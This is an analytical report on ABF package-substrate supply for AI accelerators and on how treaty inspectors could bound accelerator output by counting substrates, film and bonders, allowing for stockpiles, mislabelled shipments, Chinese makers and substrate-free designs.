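
AMD invested in dedicated substrate capacity during the first shortage, and customers are doing so on a much larger scale in the second. In August, Wang (2026) reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that Nvidia, AMD and the largest cloud companies were locking in capacity through 2028 and pressing substrate makers to plan for 2029 and 2030.

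In October Nvidia announced agreements with Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Unimicron intended to raise substrate capacity to 2.5 times the current level within three years. According to 张's *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍*, Ibiden will receive prepayments worth several billion dollars and plans to triple capacity at its Ono plant, with the new output starting in early 2028. In November Nvidia added an agreement with Kinsus, which plans to raise the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level (NVIDIA, 2026).

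Some of the extra supply will come from existing plants, without new lines. 张 reports that Samsung Electro-Mechanics can provide more capacity immediately from its Korean plants. In November the two companies amended their agreement to improve operations there. As in 2021, a determined customer can get more output from existing plants. This time, though, some of the gain may be capacity taken from other customers, since Nvidia is due to take a large share of Samsung's package-substrate capacity by 2028. An inspector who assumes that AI's share of capacity will stay at last year's level could therefore set the bound too low, even with the right figure for total capacity.

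Even on dedicated lines, accelerators will share substrate capacity with other products. The Samsung lines will make substrates for Nvidia's network switches as well as its AI processors, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026).

Substrate makers have reason to fear a repeat of 2023. Wang says they are dividing new capacity among several large customers so that they aren't left with idle factories if AI demand weakens. Ibiden's customers pay part of the cost of its expansion, some of it in advance. These arrangements shift some of the risk to chip companies, but they don't guarantee that anyone will use the new capacity.

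### How long new capacity takes

Ibiden's Ono plant is the clearest example of how long a new factory takes. Ibiden acquired the site in September 2021, at the height of the first shortage. It began construction in December 2022, completed the plant in January 2025 and scheduled mass production for October 2025 (Ibiden, 2025). That schedule spans just over four years, including nine months between completing the building and making the first products. By the end of it, the shortage that prompted the project was over, the glut that followed had mostly cleared, and the next shortage was a few months away.

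Installing machines in an existing building is faster. The next table lists when makers committed to some of their projects and when they expected production to begin.

| Project | Site purchase or announcement | First production |
|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, expansion at Gama | April 2021 | 2023 |
| Ibiden, new plant at Ono | September 2021 | October 2025 |
| Ibiden, further expansion at Gama and Ono | February 2026 | From fiscal 2027 |
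| Unimicron, expansion at Guangfu | October 2026 | Second quarter of 2027 |
| Kinsus, Youth campus | November 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Ibiden, capacity for Intel | October 2026 | 2029 |
| Ibiden, graphics-chip substrates at Ono | November 2026 | Fiscal 2030 |
| Ibiden, four new factory buildings | November 2026 | After 2030 |

In 2021, Ibiden announced a 180 billion yen expansion at Gama (*Announcement of capital on investment plan for IC packaging substrate*, 2021). It committed 151 billion yen in October 2026 (Chiang, *Ibiden expands AI packaging substrate capacity for Intel from 2029*, 2026) and another 171.5 billion yen the following month for graphics processor substrates at Ono (Morningstar, *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity*, 2026).

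Ibiden's plan for four new factory buildings is the furthest off and by far the largest. The company's president estimated that each building would cost about 500 billion yen (박, 2026, *日 이비덴, AI 반도체 기판에 2조엔 투자 추진…공장동 4개 신설*). The total of 2 trillion yen is four times what Ibiden plans to invest over the three years from fiscal 2026.

Production also starts well below full capacity. Unimicron does not expect to use all of its new capacity at Guangfu until mid-2028, about a year after production starts there. Kinsus is aiming for the third quarter of 2028.

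Slow construction gives inspectors time to find new plants. A state that decided today to build a substrate plant from bare ground would probably get little output from it before 2029, and satellite images could reveal the site long before then. For about the next two years, a sensible upper limit on physical capacity is what substrate makers could produce if they filled their current buildings with machines. A maker can exceed that limit by buying another company's factory, which an inspector who watched only construction sites would miss. In September 2026, Unimicron bought a plant at Hukou from the tyre manufacturer Bridgestone and so avoided the years it would have spent on a site and a building.

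### When AI leads the demand

Some of what happened in 2021 should happen again, because existing factories can still produce more than their nameplate capacity and customers can still reserve more than they eventually take.

But a general shortage of ABF substrates doesn't necessarily mean a shortage for accelerators. Suppose a year's supply is 100 units of area, accelerators need 50, and all other chips need 75. If substrate makers cut every order in proportion, accelerators get 40. If they fill accelerator orders first, accelerators get all 50, enough for a quarter more output, and the makers of PC and server chips share the rest.

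Accelerator companies are well placed to be first in line for scarce substrates. A hypothetical $100 substrate is about 0.3 percent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, so doubling its price would hardly affect the buyer's decision. A $10 substrate is 5 percent of the price of a $200 processor, so a doubling would matter much more to the processor's maker. In 2021 the car industry's chip suppliers lost out to Intel, and PC chipmakers could now similarly lose out to accelerator companies.

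Even with enough money, substrate makers can't quickly convert a PC line to make Rubin-size substrates. In the 2021–2022 shortage, much of the missing supply was for the kind of chip that the industry already made in huge numbers. In the 2026 shortage, makers could have idle PC lines and a long waiting list for accelerator substrates at the same time.

Larger substrates will also absorb much of the new capacity. Growth to 2.5 times the current level in three years means 36 percent a year, but a line can make only about half as many Rubin substrates as Blackwell ones. If Nvidia measured capacity in passes through build-up and moved entirely from Blackwell to Rubin over those years, 2.5 times the capacity would yield only 1.2 times as many substrates. The number of packages could grow even less if later chips use larger substrates than Rubin's.

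### How to tell whether substrates are the constraint

The best evidence of which input is limiting accelerator production is the location of unfinished goods in packaging plants, because they pile up just before the step that is short of an input. Reports of a substrate shortage aren't enough, because several inputs can be scarce at once.

| What inspectors find | Substrates are the constraint | HBM or CoWoS is the constraint |
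|---|---|---|
| Suitable substrates in stock | Almost none | Enough for weeks or months |
| Sealed modules waiting for a substrate | Many | Few |
| Effect of an extra substrate delivery | More finished packages within weeks | More stock in the warehouse |
| Profit margins at substrate makers | Usually rising | Often flat or falling |

If final testing were the constraint instead, the pile would consist of assembled packages that nobody had tested yet.

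The inspector can estimate how long the stock would last. A plant that mounts 175,000 modules a year and has 35,000 suitable substrates left in December has about ten weeks' supply, so substrates probably didn't limit its output that month. The inspector has to check this separately for each part number.

A count of substrate deliveries is most informative about accelerator production when substrates are the part in short supply, provided that customers aren't hoarding them. Plants then mount nearly every substrate they receive, so the number delivered is close to the number of accelerators made. When HBM is short instead, unused substrates accumulate, and the count becomes a looser upper limit on production unless inspectors can see the closing stock.

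Analysts without access to the plants have to rely on weaker evidence, such as profits. Unimicron's operating profit nearly tripled in 2022 while its revenue grew 34 percent, as one would expect when customers are desperate for supply. For fiscal 2026, Chiang reports that Ibiden expects net profit to grow only slightly faster than revenue, at 40 percent against 36 percent. This forecast doesn't prove that substrates are plentiful, because long contracts and shared costs may be holding Ibiden's margins down.

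Prepayments are ambiguous too. Nvidia is spending billions of dollars not only on substrates but also on packaging at Amkor and SPIL and chip testing at King Yuan Electronics, so it probably expects more than one bottleneck. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, expects supply to fall short of demand at least through the fiscal year that ends in early 2028, and Manufacturing Dive reports that she also described extreme pricing in memory.

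As of December 2026, public evidence shows that high-end substrates are scarce and that buyers expect them to remain so, but not that they limit accelerator output more than HBM or packaging does. Nvidia's plans suggest that this could change. The company expects testing capacity to double between 2026 and 2027, while substrate capacity is to grow 2.5-fold over three years, and much of that growth will go into larger substrates. If the other inputs expand on schedule, substrates could well become the tightest constraint by 2028.

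## Accelerators that a substrate count would miss

The inequality $N \le S_0 + R$ holds only if $S_0$ and $R$ include every substrate that could have gone into an accelerator. Inspectors could miss substrates from makers they don't visit, old stock that nobody declared, and accelerator substrates that a maker has labelled as something else. They would also miss any accelerator that has no substrate.

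### Chinese substrate makers

The eight largest substrate makers are all headquartered outside mainland China, so an inspection plan built around them could miss Chinese production. Shennan Circuits and Fastprint, two of the main Chinese-owned makers, are both developing FC-BGA (flip-chip ball grid array) substrates, the type that normally uses ABF. In August 2026 Fastprint had reached small-batch production, while customers were still testing and approving Shennan's products, according to 中财网's *AI算力爆发驱动ABF膜量价齐升 国产替代加速* (2026), a digest of a broker's research. Another digest, 中财网's *AI载板国产突破在即* (2026), reports that yields at both firms were improving but most high-end capacity was still abroad.

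Both companies told investors in 2025 that they could mass-produce substrates with up to 20 layers, the number Rubin's substrate needs. That doesn't show that they can make one as large as Rubin's.

Huawei's Ascend chips are the accelerators most likely to use Chinese substrates. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and rejects a widely reported figure of 200,000. Counting Ascend substrates could help settle a fourfold disagreement like this one.

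Huawei doesn't publish a list of its substrate suppliers. If the estimate of 805,000 is right, Fastprint and Shennan probably didn't make most of the substrates, since one was still producing small batches a year later and the other was still seeking approvals. Huawei may have used imports, old stock or substrates from foreign-owned plants in China. Zhen Ding's Shenzhen plant, for example, could have made between 0.8 million and 3.3 million Rubin-size substrates in 2025. No public evidence shows that it supplied Huawei, but an inspector who visited only Chinese-owned firms would miss a lot of the country's capacity.

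A substrate count would miss a modest share of the world total. KGI's growth rates imply that the world shipped at most about 13 million accelerators in 2025, so 805,000 would be at least 6 percent of them. The count could, however, miss nearly all of China's own production.

Chinese demand for substrates is growing. Wang (2026), in *ByteDance's China AI chip push hits substrate shortage*, reports that Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, the chip designer Hygon, ByteDance and large packaging companies are competing for scarce capacity. ByteDance reportedly plans to spend 100 billion yuan (US$14.9 billion) a year on substrates by 2030. That is about six times Unimicron's annualized ABF revenue in early 2026, and enough for 149 million substrates at a hypothetical $100 each. The figure probably includes finished chips or packaging work, so an inspector shouldn't convert it into a substrate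 count.

The best evidence of an uncounted substrate maker would come from the accelerators. An inspector could buy several hundred Ascend chips from different months, check their substrates for makers' marks and lot codes, and compare the copper patterns with samples from known plants. A substrate that matched none of these samples would point to an uncounted supplier.

Trade records could also help, although goods don't always travel directly. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May 26 Edition 1* (2026) describes a marked rise in Chinese memory exports through Hong Kong, possibly to get around trade restrictions. Substrates could take similar routes. Some might never enter China, because Chinese companies also package chips abroad. *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* (Wilcox, 2026) explains that the Chinese packaging company Tongfu has a plant in Penang, Malaysia, and has declined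 to say whether it packages Ascend chips there. A count of China's substrates should therefore include deliveries to Chinese-owned plants in other countries.

### Chinese film and the reported supply cut

A substrate maker missed by the count would still need build-up film, and for now would probably have to import it, because China makes less than 5 percent of the film it uses, according to 中财网's *AI封装升级引爆ABF膜需求 国产替代窗口已至* (2026). Two Chinese suppliers, Huazheng New Material and Lianhua Holdings, have begun delivering small batches. Shengyi Technology and Epoxy Base Electronic are developing their own films.

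If Chinese film stays below 5 percent of the country's use, an inspector who knows how much film China imports can account for the domestic film by adding 5.3 percent to that figure. That allowance may soon be too small. 中财网's *AI驱动ABF供需紧平衡 国产替代迎重大机遇* (2026) reports that Newfes, which Lianhua partly owns, plans to make 6.5 million square metres a year. With 20 positions per panel and a 70 percent yield, that would be enough for 19 million Rubin-size substrates. This is still only a plan, and a film has to pass long reliability tests before a chip designer will trust it in an expensive package.

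The same November digest gives world film demand as 14.17 million square metres in 2024 and 41.24 million in 2028. If demand grew at a constant annual rate, it would be about 18.5 million in 2025, nearly twice PolicyRisk's unsourced capacity figure of 10 million. The estimate scaled up from the Shenzhen plant implied 23 million, which now looks only about 25 percent too high. The conflict with accelerator shipments remains, so the error is more likely in the share of capacity that went to accelerators.

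Ajinomoto's reported 30 percent cut in supply to China gives substrate makers there a strong reason to try local film. The story appears to come from a notice Ajinomoto sent to mainland customers, not a public announcement, and it is unclear which outlet reported it first. On 18 August 2026, Li (2026) called the film China's latest pressure point in *China's AI chip ambitions collide with Ajinomoto's 95% grip on ABF film*. James reported the cut the next day. Later accounts repeat the 30 percent figure but may all rely on the same notice, so they aren't separate confirmation.

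The reason for the cut is also uncertain. *中泰证券：AI封装升级驱动 供给刚性缺口下国产替代窗口已至* (2026), 中金在线's article on a research note by the broker Zhongtai Securities, says Ajinomoto told customers it expected to run short of capacity. This fits Song's report that the company had decided to give scarce film to AI and other high-end products first. But Ajinomoto forecast in June that its existing capacity would last until 2030, according to DIGITIMES's *味之素看好ABF需求至2030年 AI需求引爆擴產不輕言漲價* (2026). Either the forecast changed quickly or capacity wasn't the only reason for the cut. James notes that the cut followed Chinese restrictions on rare-earth exports, though the timing alone doesn't show that the restrictions caused it.

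The cut in film doesn't justify an inspector lowering the bound on Chinese accelerators by 30 percent. Suppose Chinese substrate makers used 100 units of film, 40 of them for accelerators. With 70 units left, they could still make as many accelerator substrates as before by making fewer for PC chips. If Ajinomoto gives priority to AI products in China too, it may even have arranged for the cut to fall on PC chips.

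Film from Japan's Sekisui Chemical would distort the cross-check against film deliveries, but not the count of finished substrates, which includes substrates made with any supplier's film. Sekisui already supplies high-end film in volume, and large Japanese and Taiwanese substrate makers have adopted it, according to QYResearch's *ABF(味之素增材膜)*. Adding Sekisui's sales records would fix the cross-check. Glass cloth needs a similar correction, since the Chinese firms Honghe Technology and Sinoma Science now make low-expansion cloth in volume.

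### Substrates stored before the count

A state that expects a treaty can buy substrates early and use them later. Suppose a state receives 190,000 suitable substrates a year and mounts modules on only 175,000. After three years it has 45,000 in storage. If inspectors then started counting deliveries and assumed an opening stock of zero, they could underestimate the first year's possible output by 45,000, or 24 percent of a year's deliveries. The stock can be used only once, so over five years the error would shrink to 5 percent of deliveries.

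China has already stockpiled other accelerator parts on this scale. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls, and relied on them through 2024 and 2025. The United States announced limits on HBM exports on 2 December 2024 but did not require full compliance until the end of the month, and Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks to China in the meantime. Each of Huawei's 910C chips uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 875,000 of them.

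Substrates would be harder to buy in such a rush. Makers produce them to order, and by July 2026 buyers were waiting more than six months for the film alone. But treaty negotiations usually last longer than that, so a state that ordered substrates when talks began would have time to get them. The cost wouldn't stop it either, since 100,000 substrates at a hypothetical $100 each would cost $10 million.

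Substrates can remain usable after their guarantee expires, so inspectors can't rule out old stock by its age. Substrates absorb moisture, and their pads and solder slowly oxidise, so makers ship them in sealed bags with a drying agent and usually guarantee them for a limited time, often around a year. But a packaging plant can bake out the moisture, clean the pads and test a sample before using an old batch. Yield might fall, but a state trying to get around a cap could accept that. An upper bound should therefore include every stored substrate, regardless of age.

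The better protection is that each substrate fits one design, so a state can't use a stockpile of Hopper substrates to make Rubin accelerators. It could keep making Hoppers, but each would provide far less computing power than a Rubin. It could also mount newer dies on the old substrates by designing a new interposer with matching bumps. The substrate's wiring would still limit the new chip's power supply and outside connections, and the work would probably take a year or more.

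Substrates are specific to a chip design, so inspectors don't have to estimate the opening stock for newer chips, because it is zero before the part number's first shipment. If a maker has delivered 600,000 substrates for one chip since then, nobody can have made more than 600,000 of that chip. If inspectors have located 540,000 of the accelerators, at most 60,000 substrates are unaccounted for. These may be in hidden accelerators, in storage or in scrap from failed packages. This method works only if the maker's records go back to the first shipment, so a treaty should require makers to preserve them.

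For older chips with incomplete records, inspectors have to search for stored substrates in packaging plants, makers' warehouses and any storage that chip designers rent. Inventory figures in company accounts can show when a stock grew, but not what was in it.

### Accelerator substrates under another name

Counting every large server and switch substrate gives a loose upper bound on the number of accelerators. Inspectors could miss accelerators if they subtract substrates that a maker falsely says went into other products.

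HSBC puts servers at 45 percent of ABF demand in 2026 and AI chips at 27 percent. If a tenth of the substrate area attributed to servers were actually for accelerators, the AI chip share would be 31.5 percent, and accelerator production would be about 17 percent higher than the substrate count implied.

Even when no one intends to deceive, it can be unclear whether a product should count as a server processor or an accelerator. Hygon designs both, so a large substrate shipped to Hygon could be for either. AMD's MI300A combines ordinary processor dies and accelerator dies in one package. A treaty would have to say how to classify such a chip. Otherwise, a state could call it a server processor and leave it out.

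Comparing pads with the design file for the declared part number would expose a false label, and a small random sample is enough. If a fraction $p$ of the pieces in a supposed shipment of switch substrates are accelerator substrates, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of $n$ is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If one piece in 20 is false, inspectors who check 60 pieces at random have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false piece. If one in 100 is false, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. These sample sizes are the same for a shipment of ten thousand and a shipment of a million. But inspectors must be able to draw from every box, or the maker can keep the false pieces in the boxes they can't check.

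A matching pad layout proves only that the substrate fits the declared design. That design could be a disguise, such as a "switch" chip that exists only on paper. Inspectors should ask to see finished switches and compare the number sold with the number of substrates bought. If a company bought 200,000 switch substrates but sold only 120,000 switches, it should be able to show where most of the other 80,000 substrates are.

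A designer could also get around a count that excludes small substrates by building small accelerators. This would mean replacing HBM with ordinary graphics or laptop memory chips on the board and fitting the processor onto a substrate the size of a PC chip's. Patel and colleagues consider such memory too slow for leading language models that need large-scale inference or modern reinforcement learning. The accelerators would still be useful for smaller models, so whether to count them depends on what the treaty is meant to limit.

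### Accelerators without a conventional ABF substrate

Four alternatives could reduce or remove the need for the substrates that inspectors count. Some are much closer to being used in accelerators than others.

| Design | Status in late 2026 | Could it carry a competitive accelerator? |
|---|---|---|
| Glass-core substrate | Samples and early production efforts | Yes |
| Module mounted directly on the circuit board | In development | Perhaps, with much finer and flatter boards |
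| Ceramic carrier | In production for other products | Probably, but in small numbers and at high cost |
| Wafer-scale processor | On sale | Yes, for some kinds of work |

A glass-core substrate replaces the resin and glass cloth in the middle with a solid sheet of glass. Makers still laminate build-up film onto both sides, so each accelerator still has one substrate, and inspectors can still use film records to estimate the most a plant could make. Glass-cloth records are useless for these substrates because the core contains no cloth. The main risk is that inspectors overlook a new maker. For now, the count would miss almost no accelerators this way, since Shinko has shown a 22-layer sample and TrendForce describes Samsung Electro-Mechanics' schedule for larger-scale production as uncertain.

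Mounting the module directly on the board would make a substrate count more unreliable. The packaging plant would make the module as usual, but solder it to a large circuit board instead of a substrate. Under the module, the board would need wiring almost as fine as a substrate's, and it would have to stay flat when heated. A fault in one corner could ruin a board carrying several expensive modules, so companies have good reason to keep the separate substrate. Nvidia is paying billions of dollars towards substrate capacity that won't open until 2028 or later, so it evidently expects to need substrates for years.

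Inspectors could still count the special boards, recognising them by pads too fine for an ordinary packaged chip. The conversion from boards to accelerators would change, because one board may hold several accelerators. For example, 50,000 boards with four module positions each could hold 200,000 accelerators.

Makers of ceramic carriers print metal lines on thin sheets of unfired ceramic, stack the sheets and bake the stack until it hardens. IBM's large mainframes once used ceramic carriers almost 10 centimetres across with about 100 layers, so a carrier of roughly Rubin's size is physically possible. Ceramic also bends less than resin, but it has coarser lines and slower signals, and it shrinks in the furnace, which makes large pieces hard to produce accurately. A commercial company has little reason to choose ceramic for an accelerator, but a state that couldn't get ABF film might. The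 sign of this would be a chip-packaging plant buying large ceramic carriers.

A substrate count would already miss wafer-scale processors. The American company Cerebras makes each processor from almost a whole wafer. The processor is about 21.5 centimetres on each side and connects to its circuit board without a package substrate. Its working memory is on the wafer, so a count of HBM stacks would miss it too. Each processor has as much silicon as 54 of the largest ordinary dies, so a thousand uncounted wafers could matter as much as 54,000 single-die accelerators. This comparison is rough because computing power depends on more than area.

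These processors are easy to count by wafer, since TSMC makes them all and each uses one wafer. TSMC announced in 2025 that it planned to begin volume production in 2027 of a wafer-sized system that includes HBM. If large customers adopted it, a substrate count could miss more accelerators, and inspectors would need to count wafers as well.

### The corrected bound

With these gaps included, the limit on accelerator production becomes

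$$N \le R + S_0 + M + W$$

where $R$ now means deliveries from the makers that inspectors count, $S_0$ is the opening stock, $M$ is the most substrates that other makers could have supplied, and $W$ is the most accelerators made without any such substrate. $R$ should include every large substrate that inspectors haven't confirmed went into another product. For wafer-scale processors, $W$ should use an equivalent number of ordinary accelerators, because counting a whole wafer as one would hide most of its computing power.

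The hypothetical state with 20,000 substrates in stock, 190,000 deliveries and an output of 168,000 accelerators shows what the allowances cost.

| Term | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Counted deliveries, $R$ | 190,000 | Makers' shipping records |
| Opening stock, $S_0$ | 20,000 | Warehouse visits and past deliveries |
| Uncounted makers, $M$ | 30,000 | Film sent to plants outside the count |
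| Other designs, $W$ | 5,000 | Records of wafers, special boards and ceramic carriers |
| Corrected bound | 245,000 | |

The slack rises from 1.25 to 1.46. If inspectors also see the 35,000 substrates left in December, they can lower the bound to 210,000, which is still above the treaty's limit of 200,000. Without the allowances, the bound was 175,000, low enough to prove that the state had complied. To prove compliance with the allowances included, inspectors would have to lower $M$ from 30,000 to 20,000, perhaps by visiting the uncounted plants and finding that some can't make large substrates.

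China would need a far larger allowance. If it used a hypothetical 10 percent of the world's film in 2026, it would have about 2.4 million square metres. Without access to its substrate plants, inspectors would have to assume that all of this could go into accelerators. At 0.164 square metres per finished piece, it would be enough for 15 million Rubin-size substrates, about 18 times Patel and colleagues' estimate of Ascend shipments in 2025. Smaller chips would allow more. If inspectors could visit the plants and trace all the imported film, only the Chinese-made film, at most 5 percent of what China uses, would remain in doubt. The allowance would then fall to about 0.7 million substrates, which is still close to Huawei's estimated annual output.

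## Comparing the substrate bound with a bonder bound

How tightly inspectors can bound accelerator output depends more on what they know about an input than on whether they choose substrates or bonders. A count of substrates by part number usually gives a tighter upper bound than a count of bonders. A bound based on published substrate capacity is much looser, and a bonder count is about as loose if inspectors rely on the speeds in manufacturers' brochures.

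### The bonder formula

Let $B$ be the number of bonders that do one particular step, $v$ the number of placements each makes in an hour, $H$ the hours each runs in a year, $Y$ the share of packages that pass final test, and $m$ the number of placements a package needs at that step. Output is then

$$N = \frac{B \times v \times H \times Y}{m}$$

Suppose ten bonders each make 500 placements an hour for 6,000 hours a year. If each package needs $m = 11$ placements and 95 percent of packages pass, output is about 2.6 million packages. An upper bound has to assume that the machines run all 8,760 hours of the year and that every package passes, which raises the figure to 4.0 million. It should also use the smallest $m$ of any accelerator in the count.

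The result depends heavily on which bonding step the inspector chooses. The table shows how many packages a year one bonder could serve at each step if it made 1,000 placements an hour for all 8,760 hours. It assumes eight HBM stacks of eight memory dies each, and 11 placements on the interposer, as in the test package that Hu and colleagues built.

| Bonding step | Placements per package | Packages per bonder per year |
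|---|---|---|
| Stacking memory dies into HBM | 64 | 137,000 |
| Placing dies and HBM on the interposer | 11 | 796,000 |
| Mounting the module on the substrate | 1 | 8,760,000 |

The mounting step has the simplest conversion, and each placement uses one substrate, so placement records can be compared directly with substrate deliveries. But overlooking a single mounting machine could make the bound too low by millions of packages. Overlooking an HBM bonder causes a much smaller error, but a state that imports finished HBM stacks needs no stacking bonders, so counting them would reveal little about its output.

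### How fast bonders work and how many there are

A thermo-compression bonder presses each die into place and heats it until the solder melts. A flip-chip bonder only places the die, and an oven later melts the solder on many packages at once. SemiAnalysis' *Advanced Packaging Part 3* gives 500 to 1,000 dies an hour for an advanced thermo-compression bonder, which costs about $1.25 million. A flip-chip bonder places 3,000 to 10,000 an hour and costs about $450,000.

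Specifications from the Dutch maker Besi show how much these speeds depend on the job. *Datacon 8800 TC advanced* lists up to 1,000 placements an hour for dies of 2 to 16 millimetres, and Besi's brochure gives up to 4,000 without dipping each die in flux. *9800 TC next* lists up to 2,500 for a newer model. The flip-chip machine in *Datacon 8800 FC QUANTUM advX* reaches 10,000, with chips of up to 40 millimetres.

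An inspector can't apply these speeds to accelerator modules. Even Hopper's interposer, 46 millimetres on its longer side, is too large for the first and last of these machines. The 9800 TC next can take dies up to 70 millimetres square, but Besi still lists the heater for the larger dies as a future product.

Its rating of 2,500 an hour is also based on a one-second bond. If the rating is for the version with two bonding units working in parallel, each unit spends 2.9 seconds on a placement. A ten-second bond would raise that to 11.9 seconds and cut the machine's output to about 600 an hour.

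The number of machines is uncertain too. ASMPT, a Singapore-based equipment maker, has more than 500 thermo-compression bonders installed worldwide, but they are spread across all three bonding steps. For the mounting step alone, it announced an order for 19 machines. In December 2025, ASMPT (2025) announced 15 more for a packaging company that works with a leading chip manufacturer. ASMPT (2026) reported orders for more than 50 in July.

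At 1,000 placements an hour, those 50 machines could mount 438 million modules a year, far more than the world needs. Customers would be unlikely to buy so many machines unless each one worked much more slowly on large modules.

For HBM, an analyst can estimate bonder sales from revenue. Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Secures 71% Global Market Share in TC Bonders This Year* puts Hanmi's revenue from HBM bonders at about 366 billion won in the first three quarters of 2025. Herald Business gives a price of roughly 3 billion won per machine, so Hanmi sold about 122. Hanmi's 71.2 percent share of revenue implies that all makers together sold about 171. TrendForce cites a 90 percent share for Hanmi in bonders for one HBM generation. Using that share instead would lower the total to about 136.

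Either way, this estimate covers only nine months of sales. At 1,000 placements an hour, 171 machines could stack enough HBM for 23 million packages a year, not counting the machines that memory makers already had.

Inspectors also need to visit several companies. Zeng, an analyst at the market-research firm IDC, reports in *AI Compute Boom Propels Foundry 2.0 Market to USD 360 billion* (2026) that TSMC is outsourcing more packaging, including the on-substrate step, to the Taiwanese packaging company ASE. New bonder suppliers are also entering the market. Financial News' *“Targeting Taiwan’s Packaging Market,” HANMI Semiconductor Participates in SEMICON Taiwan* (2026) describes separate Hanmi models for mounting chips on substrates and on wafers. Inspectors can therefore use a machine's model number to tell which step it was built for, though the plant may use it for other products.

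### What better bonder records are worth

The hypothetical state with a treaty limit of 200,000 accelerators mounted 175,000 modules and finished 168,000 working packages. Suppose two bonders did all the mounting.

| What inspectors know about the two bonders | Upper bound | Slack |
|---|---|---|
| A rated speed of 1,000 an hour | 17,520,000 | 104 |
| A speed of 40 an hour, timed on real modules | 700,800 | 4.2 |
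| The timed speed, and 3,000 running hours per machine | 240,000 | 1.4 |
| The number of placements in the machine logs | 175,000 | 1.04 |

Timing the bonders removes most of the slack in the bonder bound. An inspector could do this with a stopwatch in an afternoon, but the plant might run the machines slowly during the visit. To get an upper bound, inspectors should therefore find the fastest setting that still makes sound joints, perhaps by asking the bonder's maker to run a test.

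The last row uses a count of bonding work done instead of bonder capacity, and it matches the best substrate bound for the same state. Machine logs could provide this count, since Besi's machines record bonding data and the 8800 TC advanced can track individual components. But the packaging company controls the logs and is the company most likely to be hiding output, so inspectors would still want the substrate maker's records.

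### How many accelerators the world made in 2025

Comparing slack for a real year requires an estimate of actual output. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, has modelled the components that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon use in their accelerators. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds unsold chips to estimated chip sales. It then multiplies the totals by the logic wafers, CoWoS wafers and HBM that each chip needs, allowing for yield, and divides the results by estimated world supply.

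Including unsold chips matters because each one has used a substrate. Epoch AI estimates that US export controls left 600,000 to 700,000 of Nvidia's H20 chips unsold in 2025, and it cites a report that Nvidia held about 700,000 H200s at the end of the year. An inspector who compared substrate deliveries with sales might mistake these 1.3 to 1.4 million chips for hidden production.

The model's figures are in wafers and dollars, so an analyst has to derive the number of packages. Epoch AI estimates spending on "auxiliary" components at $5.3 billion in 2025, at no more than about $800 per chip, which implies at least 6.6 million packages. KGI's growth rates imply at most about 13 million.

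A third figure falls between them. Epoch AI's chip sales estimates add up to 2.25 million accelerators in the third quarter of 2024, a pace of 9 million a year. The comparisons below use 10 million for 2025. If the real number was 13 million, every slack figure would be 23 percent lower; if it was 6.6 million, every slack figure would be about 50 percent higher. This much uncertainty is normal for these data: most of the 90 percent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span about a factor of two.

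### Why inputs made mostly for AI give tighter bounds

If a fraction $a$ of an input's capacity goes into accelerators, a bound that counts the whole capacity has a slack of

$$\frac{1}{a}$$

If the inspector converts capacity into packages correctly, the bound is about 11 percent above true output when accelerators use 90 percent of an input, and ten times true output when they use 10 percent.

Epoch AI's 2025 shares for the four US designers can be compared with accelerators' share of ABF capacity. That share is about 18 percent, which is HSBC's 21 percent AI share of ABF demand multiplied by KGI's 84 percent ratio of demand to supply.

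| Input | Share of 2025 supply used for accelerators | Slack from this share alone |
|---|---|---|
| HBM, by value | 90% | 1.1 |
| CoWoS packaging | 87% | 1.15 |
| ABF substrate capacity | 18% | 5.7 |
| Advanced logic wafers | 10% | 10 |

ABF falls between logic wafers and HBM or CoWoS, but is much closer to logic wafers, because makers can convert some of their general capacity to accelerator substrates, though not all of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that suppliers make HBM and CoWoS packages almost entirely for AI, while phones, PCs and network chips also use advanced logic. Accelerator companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding other customers, but more HBM required new production lines.

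The exact shares depend on the production lags assumed. Epoch AI also published an estimate with different lags, in which the four designers' share of both CoWoS and HBM is above 90 percent and their share of logic is about 12 percent. These differences would not change the order in the table.

ABF will probably move up the scale. If AI chips reach 36 percent of ABF demand in 2028, as HSBC forecasts, and the plants run at full capacity, the slack calculated from this share will fall to 2.8. Logic may also move up, because Epoch AI expects accelerators to take more of the most advanced wafers as Nvidia's Rubin shifts to TSMC's 3-nanometre process.

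Epoch AI doesn't track substrates separately. Its *FAQ* includes them in auxiliary costs with the circuit board and final assembly, and that category made up only about a tenth of component spending in 2025. Substrate supply can still give a tight bound on accelerator production, because each package needs one substrate whatever the substrate costs.

The cost figures allow a rough check on ABF's place in the table. I-Connect007 reports that ABF substrate output was worth $7.72 billion in 2025, according to Taiwan's circuit-board association and the research institute ITRI. Even if all auxiliary spending had gone to substrates, the four designers would have bought at most 69 percent of that output. If AI's share of value matched HSBC's 21 percent, accelerator substrates would have cost $1.6 billion, or about $160 each for 10 million packages. That price is plausible, but nobody has published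 the actual one.

### How the 2024–2025 bottlenecks changed the bounds

An input's slack also depends on whether it is in short supply. CoWoS packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. The four designers used 98 percent of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 99 percent in the next quarter, so a bound based on that capacity, with a perfect conversion, would have had a slack of only 1.02 and then 1.01. TSMC then expanded capacity quickly, and by the fourth quarter of 2025 the designers' share had fallen to 84 percent, which would give a slack of 1.19.

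By contrast, the four designers' share of HBM use by value rose from about 64–68 percent during 2024 to 97 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025. Nvidia's newer chips needed much more memory, and US export controls cut off most Chinese buyers. Over that period, the slack of an HBM bound fell from about 1.5 to 1.03.

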